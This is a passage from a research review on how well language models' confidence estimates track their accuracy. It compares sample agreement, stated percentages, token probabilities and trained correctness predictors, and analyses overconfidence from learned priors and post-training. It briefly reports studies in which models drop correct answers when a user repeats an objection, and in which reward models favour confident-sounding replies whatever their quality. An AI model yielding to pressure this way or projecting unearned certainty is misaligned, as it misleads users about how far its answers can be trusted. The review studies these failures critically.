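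| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Agreement had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. On SimpleQA it got 48% of the questions right, but its agreement averaged 84%, and its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. The comparison is also somewhat biased against stated confidence, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable number as 100%.

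The held-out estimate had a lower ECE than the same-sample estimate in all 15 cases, but never by more than 0.02. This is weaker evidence for the held-out estimate than it seems, because all five models were overconfident, so any method that lowers confidence will tend to improve ECE, whether or not it measures agreement more accurately. Wang and colleagues prove that on some moderately hard questions, the held-out estimate has a lower ECE even though it is further from the value that unlimited sampling would give.

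Agreement was usually better calibrated than stated confidence, but both were badly calibrated. Mistral Large got 5% of the HLE questions right, yet its most common answer to a question made up nearly three-quarters of its responses on average. The study reports only calibration error for these comparisons, so it doesn't show which signal better ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Long scientific answers

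Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested whether agreement still works when answers are hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Their benchmark contains 685,000 answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 open-weight models. They applied four confidence methods to the same answers from post-trained models, including reasoning models, so differences between the methods can't come from differences in the answers.

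Only answer agreement worked well. Stated confidence mostly took a few high values and showed no relation to accuracy in ordinary post-trained models, though OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did a little better on hard questions. P(True), the token probability that the model gives to its own answer being true, was close to 100% for many models almost regardless of the answer. Claim-conditioned probability estimates for each token how sure the model is of that token's meaning, then multiplies the results. It fails on long answers because the product shrinks with every token, reaching 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens even at 99% per token.

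Agreement among ten answers, by contrast, rose with accuracy across model families and datasets. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-training and step-by-step reasoning often break calibration. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues show calibration plots and ECE, but their main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if confidence is far too high or too low. The correlation also gives every non-empty bin the same weight, however few answers it holds.

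On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each of the four options separately as right or wrong. A model that rejected every option would be right on three judgements out of four, so high agreement is easier to justify here than on an open question with thousands of possible answers. I think the benchmark is good evidence that agreement is more informative than the other three methods on structured problems, but weaker evidence that a figure of 80% means an 80% chance of being right.

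### When a model repeats its mistakes

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a wrong answer can be stable. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may give that answer ten times out of ten, and asking it more times would not reveal the error.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines such errors. An error is self-consistent if the model answers wrongly with random sampling switched off, and 15 more answers drawn with sampling on all mean the same thing as the first. No agreement threshold can catch these errors without also rejecting every right answer. Stable errors can be common. When Yuan and colleagues asked the early ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, it gave the same answer every time for 59% of the test samples it got wrong.

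Low agreement can also mislead when a question is ambiguous. A model asked who won the World Cup in 2023 might answer Spain, South Africa or Australia and be right each time, since these countries won the women's football, rugby and men's cricket tournaments. Müller and colleagues list ambiguous questions, repeated errors and faulty grouping as the three conditions that make agreement unreliable. They found no sign that any of the three was widespread in their benchmark, which had clear questions and easily compared answers.

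Measuring agreement between repeated answers has worked less well on other hard questions. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) sampled repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B and calculated several measures of agreement. On a difficult mix of questions, all of them were close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and drawing more samples didn't help. The same code worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, so a bug is unlikely to explain this.

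### Cost and lack of variation

Measuring agreement takes compute in proportion to the number of answers. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the average answer in the long-form benchmark was 2,403 tokens. With ten answers for each of four options, one question takes about 96,000 tokens, not counting the extra calls that extract and compare the conclusions. That may be acceptable for a one-off test, but it is a lot for a product that has to give a confidence with every reply.

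The method also needs answers that can vary. If a provider fixed the temperature at or near zero, every question would get about 100% agreement. ECE would then equal the error rate, and AUROC would be 0.5. Reasoning can have a similar effect if a model reasons differently each time but always reaches the same answer. Müller and colleagues observed that gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several. They measured how this affected the token probabilities of the final answer, so its effect on agreement among repeated answers is less certain.

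Even a small model at an ordinary temperature may show little variation across repeated answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. The model was right all ten times on 963 questions, wrong all ten times (though not necessarily with the same answer) on 729, and sometimes right on only the remaining 15%. Anyone who uses agreement should therefore report the share of questions with unanimous answers, because agreement can't rank those questions against each other.

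### Token probabilities from another model

If the model that answers hides its token probabilities, a tester can try borrowing them from one that doesn't. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, put the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. They kept GPT-4's answer, but used as its confidence the probability that Llama 2 gave to Llama 2's own answer, even when the two answers differed. They did the same for two other closed models. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 question sets:

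| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's token probability | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The second model's probabilities greatly improved confidence estimates for GPT-3.5, but on their own they barely improved those for GPT-4. On TruthfulQA they did worse than GPT-4's stated confidence, with an AUROC of about 0.54 compared with 0.67.

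For GPT-4 the mixture worked best, mainly because it broke ties. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values and stated 0.9 for half the questions. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1% in the mixture keeps those values near 0.9 but ranks them. If Llama 2 gives 80% on one question and 40% on another, the new values are 0.8999 and 0.8995. This adjustment alone raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.69.

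The method works to the extent that both models get the same questions wrong. Correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.39 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, compared with 0.19 between the smaller Llama 2 13B and GPT-4. But a second model that never sees the first model's answer can only estimate how hard the question is, so its confidence is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

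These models are now old, and a stand-in may be less useful when the gap in ability is wider. Hayes and colleagues drew five answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the agreement among them as the confidence for much stronger models. AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. The 2023 method used token probabilities and a larger stand-in, so this result doesn't test it directly. Work on stand-ins continues, for example in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which includes GPT-4 among its models.

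### Predictors that read the question and the answer

A second model that also reads the answer can do more than estimate difficulty. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to do this and called the method APRICOT. They collected a chat model's answers to about 12,000 questions with known solutions and grouped the questions by meaning. The training target for each answer was the chat model's accuracy on that question's group. If the chat model got 14 of 20 similar questions right, the target for all 20 answers, including the six wrong ones, was 70%. The small model learned to predict these targets from the text of the question and answer.

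For GPT-3.5 on trivia, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for stated percentages, but the stated percentages were slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.06. On questions about a given passage, APRICOT was much better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.54 and an ECE of 0.02 against 0.25. A version given only the question also predicted fairly well, so APRICOT partly learned which kinds of question GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. Adding the answer improved the predictions further.

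APRICOT needs a new predictor for each chat model, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Later methods remove these limits to different degrees. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses simple statistical classifiers that need no extra calls to the chat model, but it needs a separate classifier for each dataset. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) puts the chat model's name in the predictor's prompt, so one predictor can cover several models.

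Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues released in September 2026, goes furthest. They trained one predictor on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. More than half of the questions came with images, because strong models still make plenty of mistakes on those. On new questions answered by the same models, the results were:

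| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled with labelled data | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Rescaled stated confidence has the lower ECE, but Pinocchio is so much better at ranking answers that it wins on the Brier score.

It also worked on models it had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.814 across 13 such models, including GPT-6 Astra. Calibration carried over less well. On four open-weight models, ECE was 0.259 and fell to 0.058 after the researchers relabelled the scores using 100 graded answers.

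A small predictor can detect the mistakes of a much stronger model, probably without solving the problems itself, since a version with only 0.8 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 8 billion. It doesn't depend on hedging alone, because deleting words such as "maybe" from the answers hardly changed AUROC, and inserting them lowered it by only 0.02. It doesn't depend on question difficulty alone either. On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, it still tended to rank the right answers higher.

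Pinocchio may lose some of its advantage outside benchmarks. Its input includes the names of the benchmark and the chat model, and without these its AUROC drops from 0.863 to 0.813. A real user's question doesn't come from a named benchmark, so the lower figure is the better guide to everyday use. It is still well above the 0.65 that the researchers got by combining stated confidence with answer length.

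### Training a model to state what sampling would show

Estimating confidence would take the least compute if a model could state, in a single reply, the confidence that sampling many answers would reveal. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to do this in a preregistered study, publishing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The training targets came from the 2,000 trivia questions described above. The target was 5% for a question the model got wrong in all ten attempts, 95% for one it got right in all ten, and in between for the rest.

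These targets count correct answers, so they require an answer key. If the model repeats one wrong answer ten times, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. Using the key also explains why the paper's ten-answer signal has a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999, which nobody could achieve by counting matching answers alone.

The preregistered attempt failed. The training set included only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. As a result, almost all the confidence targets were near 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which meant stopping under the rules set in advance.

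Cacioli then ran an unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the model's own token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets, not from extra training on the format.

The trained model had learned only two confidence levels, and accuracy was again about 7 points lower than before training:

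| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

Mean confidence and accuracy are both about 50%, but only because two large errors cancel out. The ECE from this table is about 0.18. The confidence values roughly separate "probably wrong" from "probably right", but a user would have to relabel them as 22% and 77% before treating them as probabilities. The experiment used one small model and one training run for each version, so the second result needs a planned replication.

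## Overconfidence from strong prior associations

Of the five datasets in the early ChatGPT tests, modified arithmetic was the only one on which accuracy fell as stated confidence rose. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a *semantic prior*, an association learned in training that can override the prompt. In this case, the model associates the plus sign with ordinary addition.

One of their problems introduces an arrow as the symbol for "a simple mathematical operation" and gives five examples, such as 980 + 605 → 1586 and 660 + 623 → 1284. Each result is one more than the sum, so the correct answer to the last line, 200 + 179 →, is 380. ChatGPT answered 379, pointed out that 200 + 179 equals 379, and gave its confidence as 100%.

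### The modified arithmetic results, recalculated

The paper divides the problems into ordinary ones, where the arrow works like an equals sign, and altered ones, where it doesn't. For each kind, it counts the right and wrong answers at 90%, 95% and 100% confidence. The means in the last column follow from those counts.

| Problems | Right | Wrong | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 131 | 0 | 98.1% |
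| Altered | 0 | 138 | 98.9% |
| Altered, with step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 128 | 99.6% |
| Altered, with the rule explained | 22 | 116 | 99.6% |

ChatGPT got every ordinary problem right and every altered one wrong, and it was 0.9 points more confident on the altered ones. Step-by-step reasoning produced no right answers. In the last version, the prompt told ChatGPT to understand the arrow's meaning before answering and gave "the sum of two numbers plus one" as an example. That raised accuracy to 16%, but mean confidence was 99.6% for both right and wrong answers.

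The negative correlation depends on that 0.9-point gap. For the ordinary and altered problems combined, accuracy was 73% at 90% confidence, 58% at 95% and 45% at 100%. The correlation is almost −1 across these three levels but only −0.16 across the 269 individual answers. (The published figure of −33.45% presumably includes answers at other confidence levels.) ChatGPT's confidence hardly changed when its accuracy fell from 100% to zero, so the correlation doesn't show that it was noticeably surer when it was wrong.

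The table leaves out 31 of the 300 problems in the sample, which could affect the comparison. The published mean confidence for the whole dataset, 96.73%, is lower than the mean for either kind of problem, so ChatGPT's confidence in the missing answers must have been lower, about 81% on average. If all 31 were answers to altered problems, its mean confidence on those problems would be 95.7%. That would reverse the gap, but ChatGPT would still be only 2.4 points less confident on problems where its accuracy was more than 90 points lower.

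The other two proxies did no better on this dataset. ChatGPT called 90.4% of its right answers true, and 90.0% of its wrong ones. When the researchers repeated a question, ChatGPT always gave the same answer, so agreement couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Remapping the stated confidence with labelled data would also fail. It would change "100%" to 45% both for ordinary problems, which ChatGPT always got right, and for altered ones, which it always got wrong.

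### Misreading the question or misjudging the answer

The correct answer to 200 + 179 is 379. If ChatGPT didn't notice that the arrow had a new meaning, its confidence could have been justified for the question as it understood it. Its mistake would then be more in reading the question than in judging its own accuracy.

To a user, the result is still overconfidence, because a stated confidence should allow for the chance that the model misunderstood the question. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the arrow means ordinary addition, and 99% sure of the sum if it does. Its confidence in 379 should be about 69%. But a model that misreads questions needs clearer instructions or a check on its interpretation, while one that misjudges its answers needs better confidence estimates.

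Misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT still got 116 of 138 problems wrong after the prompt explained the rule. But the prompt only described what the arrow would mean "if" the result were the sum plus one, and left ChatGPT to check this against the examples. A plain statement of the rule would have been a better test.

It is also unclear whether the prior caused the high confidence. The prior explains why ChatGPT wrote 379, but ChatGPT was very confident on almost everything. On analytic entailment, its mean confidence was 96.4% and its accuracy was 55.7%, so its 99% confidence on the sum doesn't need a special explanation.

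Another possibility is that the confidence simply follows from having given an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* describes an experiment that fits this.

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), researchers replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one and asked the model for its confidence. Confidence fell about as much as it did after other substitutions. They conclude that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. In the published example from modified arithmetic, ChatGPT also wrote its answer first and its confidence last.

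Stated confidence can be just as unresponsive when no rule has changed. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by having a user press them to revise their answers. Many answers changed, but no model's mean confidence moved by more than 7.9 points in any version of the test. A model could give up a correct answer after the user made the same assertion three times, then report almost the same confidence in its new answer.

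ChatGPT's accuracy rose with its confidence on TruthfulQA, which is also a problem for the explanation based on priors. The test's questions target common misconceptions, so strong but wrong associations should cause confident errors there too. Strong priors therefore don't always stop confidence from tracking accuracy.

One possible reason for the difference is that text about a popular myth often includes the correction, while hardly any text gives 380 as the result of 200 + 179. TruthfulQA also lists the right answer among the options. Its questions vary in difficulty, so a model's confidence can vary with how hard they are. In the breakdown for modified arithmetic, every answer to one kind of problem was right and every answer to the other kind was wrong, so ChatGPT's confidence could only have matched its accuracy if it had told the two kinds apart.

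### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would put several hundred problems of each of these kinds to the same model:

1. ordinary sums with the arrow
2. the same sums with the altered arrow
3. the same altered rule with an invented symbol in place of the plus sign, so that nothing suggests ordinary addition
4. long multiplications that the model gets wrong about as often as the altered sums, but for which it has no familiar wrong answer

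For each problem, the tester would ask for the answer and a confidence. In a separate conversation, the tester would show the same examples and ask what the rule is, again with a confidence. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model misreads the rule | When it answers 379, it also names ordinary addition as the rule, and it is sure of both |
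| A familiar answer raises confidence | Wrong answers to altered sums get more confidence than wrong answers to multiplications |
| Confidence is high on every task | Both kinds of wrong answer get about the same confidence, even if the model can name the right rule |

The third kind of problem replaces the plus sign with an invented symbol to test whether the plus sign causes the errors. If the model does just as badly, it can't infer the rule from the examples, and the prior isn't needed to explain the errors.

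The early ChatGPT would be a poor subject for this experiment even if it were still available. Its confidence on ordinary sums averaged 98%, which left almost no room for a rise. The test needs a model that uses more of the confidence scale, or a second measure such as token probabilities.

### When priors override examples and instructions

Researchers have studied the underlying errors much more than the confidence that goes with them. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether a model would follow examples that contradicted the meaning of the labels. For instance, the prompt contained positive film reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review for the model to label. The study used six tasks with two labels each, 16 examples per label and 100 test items per task.

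The test items kept their original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples scores below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored about 10% if it had always followed the flipped examples, so it followed them most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show how confident a model was when it answered from its prior associations instead of the examples.

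These results make ChatGPT's zero on altered sums look less inevitable, since text-davinci-002, a somewhat older model from the same company, could override a prior. But it had 32 examples to learn from, compared with five in the arithmetic problems, and the tasks were different. Training also matters. Google's base model PaLM got as low as 31% with flipped labels, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never followed them more often than random guessing would.

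*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that further training can reverse this. Instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels much better after training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, although none of the training examples had flipped labels.

More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a mixture of the two behaviours in small models. About half of their predictions on film reviews matched the flipped labels. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate has to be zero when there are only two labels, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one.

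Flipped labels don't show whether a model has understood the new rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks, including chess, programming and drawing, and also asked a simpler question to check that the model had understood each change.

Their arithmetic task is the closest to modified arithmetic. The model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. In the check, it had to give the next number, such as 20 after 18.

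| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Base 9, step by step | Comprehension check, base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100.0% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 77.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 98.7% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 53.5% |

GPT-3.5 passed 77% of the base-9 counting checks but got only 6.6% of the base-9 sums right. If misinterpreting the base had been its only problem, it should have got about three-quarters of the sums right. So a model can apparently interpret a new rule correctly and still fail to apply it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because counting in base 9 is easier than adding in it, and some of the errors may be failed attempts at base-9 addition rather than base-10 sums.

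Two other results suggest that familiarity mattered. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9, which is closer to base 10 but less common in text. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 38.6% to 88.4%.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but they included a comprehension check, which the ChatGPT experiment lacked. Adding one would take only one extra question per problem.

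Older work did suggest a link between model size and misplaced confidence. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) told a model to redefine π as 462 and asked for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. In more than half of the model families, the largest model scored at or below chance. The person who submitted the task expected larger models to be more confident in the usual definitions, but a choice between two options mainly shows which definition the model used. *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail* (2023) tested models on Python code with swapped standard function names and reports that some became more confident in their wrong predictions as model size increased.

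### High certainty without a misleading prior

Models can also be very sure of a wrong answer even when their learned association is correct. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one without random sampling and five with it. They then put the questions in two new settings. In one, the user was a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the text contained a few deliberate mistakes.

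Some of the answers were now wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to the same question have the same meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold.

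For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, these errors recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict. Of all the high-certainty errors made in either setting, 27% occurred in both. Random samples of the same size, drawn from the model's errors, would have overlapped by less than 4%.

The study used stricter rules than necessary, which makes its result more convincing. It excluded doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the right answer, which removed between 10% and 45% of the errors. It also set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because the natural mix, with few wrong answers, gave a lower threshold and a larger share of high-certainty errors.

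Simhi and colleagues measured confidence from probabilities and repeated answers rather than from a stated percentage. Their results also count against priors as a general explanation of overconfidence, because a change in the surrounding text made the models abandon a familiar, correct answer with high certainty. In modified arithmetic, by contrast, ChatGPT gave the familiar answer even though it was wrong.

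### Altered rules in newer models

GPT-4 could already follow some altered rules that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports a test in which models saw two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 5. This is a single question, but it closely resembles modified arithmetic, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is related to the ChatGPT model in those tests.

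Later models still make such mistakes. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short logic problems, some of which redefine a familiar symbol. In one, AB means "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B", and the model has to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ is "not A" and the plus sign means "or". The expression is then always true, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the conventional answer, B. On the problems with redefined symbols, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 71.4%.

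Those percentages match six and five correct answers out of seven, so they can't support a ranking. The paper calls the errors confident, but this refers to the tone of the replies, and confidence was neither requested nor measured.

Larger-scale evidence from code shows the same reliance on prior associations. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models formal rules for running a program, with the meanings of some common operators swapped. Such rules had helped several models when the operators had their normal meanings, but those models' performance fell sharply after the swap.

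The most detailed recent evidence comes from physics. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, wrote problems about 72 physical mechanisms, each in matching versions where a one-sentence difference changes whether a standard formula applies. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase when the increase is small, but for a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71.

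Across 16 open-model setups, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower when the standard formula didn't apply. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of that formula's answer. Warning the models that the formula was invalid recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. Giving them the correct formula closed most of the gap.

Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula was valid. It called the formula invalid for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it held, so its judgement was somewhat informative. But its wrong answers matched the formula's result about as often when it had called the formula valid (52%) as when it had called it invalid (53%).

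Results from DeepSeek, a newer model, therefore give some support to both explanations of the ChatGPT result. DeepSeek failed to identify the problem about two-thirds of the time, which is a misreading. In other cases it identified the problem but used the formula anyway. However, these are yes-or-no judgements about a formula, and the main results don't include the model's confidence in its final answer.

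The strongest models avoid most of these mistakes if they can reason first. Ran and colleagues tested frontier models on 46 similar problems, and every model with reasoning switched on solved 97% to 99%. GPT-5.5 solved 78.3% with reasoning switched off. ChatGPT, by contrast, got no altered sums right, even when it worked step by step.

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a recent altered-rule test that measures confidence. It gave new values to well-known physical constants and units, and reports that larger models did worse and showed more "false confidence". The abstract doesn't define that term or give a figure for it, so the result can't be compared with ChatGPT's 98.9%. Kale argues more generally that models draw confidence from memorised solutions, and found an inconsistency of over 45% in models' judgements of which science and maths problems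 were feasible.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares a model's stated confidence on ordinary and altered versions of the same problems. Current models get far fewer altered problems wrong than ChatGPT did, but it is unknown whether they are still almost certain of their answer when they get one wrong.

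## How post-training and the chat format inflate confidence

Chat models are also overconfident on ordinary questions, where nothing in the prompt contradicts what they learned. Much of that overconfidence appears during post-training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this observation to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated, but it became poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI kept the model's weights private, so other researchers have had to look for the cause in open-weight models.

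### Base models and their chat versions

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six models, one smaller and one larger from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The researchers ran each chat model with and without the template to separate the template's effect from that of post-training.

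On MMLU questions, post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The other three signals followed the same order. Averaged over the six models, the ECE values are:

| Signal | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
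| Token probability of the answer | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Base models have well-calibrated token probabilities, but the percentages they state are poorly calibrated even before post-training. Post-training made the stated percentages worse.

The loss of calibration varied widely between models. With the template, ECE for token probabilities rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model than in the larger one. The template's effect was less consistent than the training's, and for P(True) the template lowered ECE in three of the six models.

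For the last three signals, the researchers asked for a confidence in each of the four options in turn. A model that states 95% for every option would get an ECE of 0.70, because only one option in four is right. If the researchers scored only the answers the model chose, and 75% of those were right, its ECE would be 0.20. The values in those rows are therefore not comparable with ECE from studies that score only chosen answers.

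The paper says the token probabilities were also scored over all four options, but the published numbers don't fit that. Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 at 58.1% accuracy. At that accuracy, a score averaged over four options could not exceed 0.36, because their probabilities add up to at most 100%. A model that puts nearly 100% on its chosen answer and is wrong 41.9% of the time would score about 0.42, so the token-probability scores probably cover only the chosen answers. If so, post-training left this model assigning nearly 100% to almost every answer it chose.

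Some of the template's small effect on token probabilities, 2.7 points, may come from how the probability was measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, and a template changes that text.

### The model's own answer and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of the options given as the answer, either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

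| Signal | Extra confidence when the answer is the assistant's | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

All six models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared to be their own, on all three signals, but the size of the effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. In GPT-5.2, the only closed model, it ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points depending on the signal. The average effect was also positive on school maths, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

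The answers were the model's "own" only in a loose sense, because the researchers inserted every option in turn, including those the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an answer's place in the conversation, not the effect of having worked the answer out. The wording of the question also differed, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

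This result is compatible with the readiness of chat models to drop an answer when a user objects. The user in this experiment presents an answer without arguing for it, so the model faces no pressure to agree.

The finding suggests a remedy that needs only text. A tester can copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for the confidence there, much like the self-probing that Xiong and colleagues tried in 2023. The stated confidence should be lower and usually better calibrated, but it may not be better at picking out errors. The confidences in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. When totals are that high, lowering every number will improve both ECE and the Brier score. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved.

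### Reward models that favour confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred reply higher. The chat model then answers new prompts, and training shifts it towards replies with high scores. If the reward model scores confident replies higher whether or not they are right, the chat model will learn to sound confident.

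In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two pairs of open models before and after preference training. They asked the models common-sense questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before the training and clustered at the top of the scale after it.

The reward-model test used pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and added a line with a random confidence score to each. In one version, the same reply appeared twice, once with a score from 7 to 10 and once with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the reply was the worse one of its original pair. When the worse reply in a pair had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often.

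This shows a bias, but not that the bias caused the overconfidence. Leng and colleagues note that existing data for training reward models rarely include a stated confidence, so a line such as "Confidence: 9" was unfamiliar input to these models. In their standard RLHF runs, the prompts never asked for a confidence, so the chat model was never rewarded for a high number, yet it still became more overconfident. The bias would have to work indirectly, for example by rewarding an assured tone in ordinary replies, which then carries over to the numbers.

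Their two remedies give somewhat stronger evidence. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the reply with its confidence line removed, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% stated confidence, a reply that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reply scores above the average.

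Both remedies reduced calibration error compared with standard RLHF. On school maths, retraining the reward model lowered the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. A control run used prompts that asked for confidence but kept the original reward model. The resulting model was less well calibrated than with either remedy, so practice at stating numbers doesn't explain the improvement.

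### Preference training that favours one answer

Xiao and colleagues propose a different cause, which affects the token probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched this preference would split its probability between the two replies 70/30. Training on such pairs tends to push A's share too high, perhaps to 99%, an effect known as preference collapse. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

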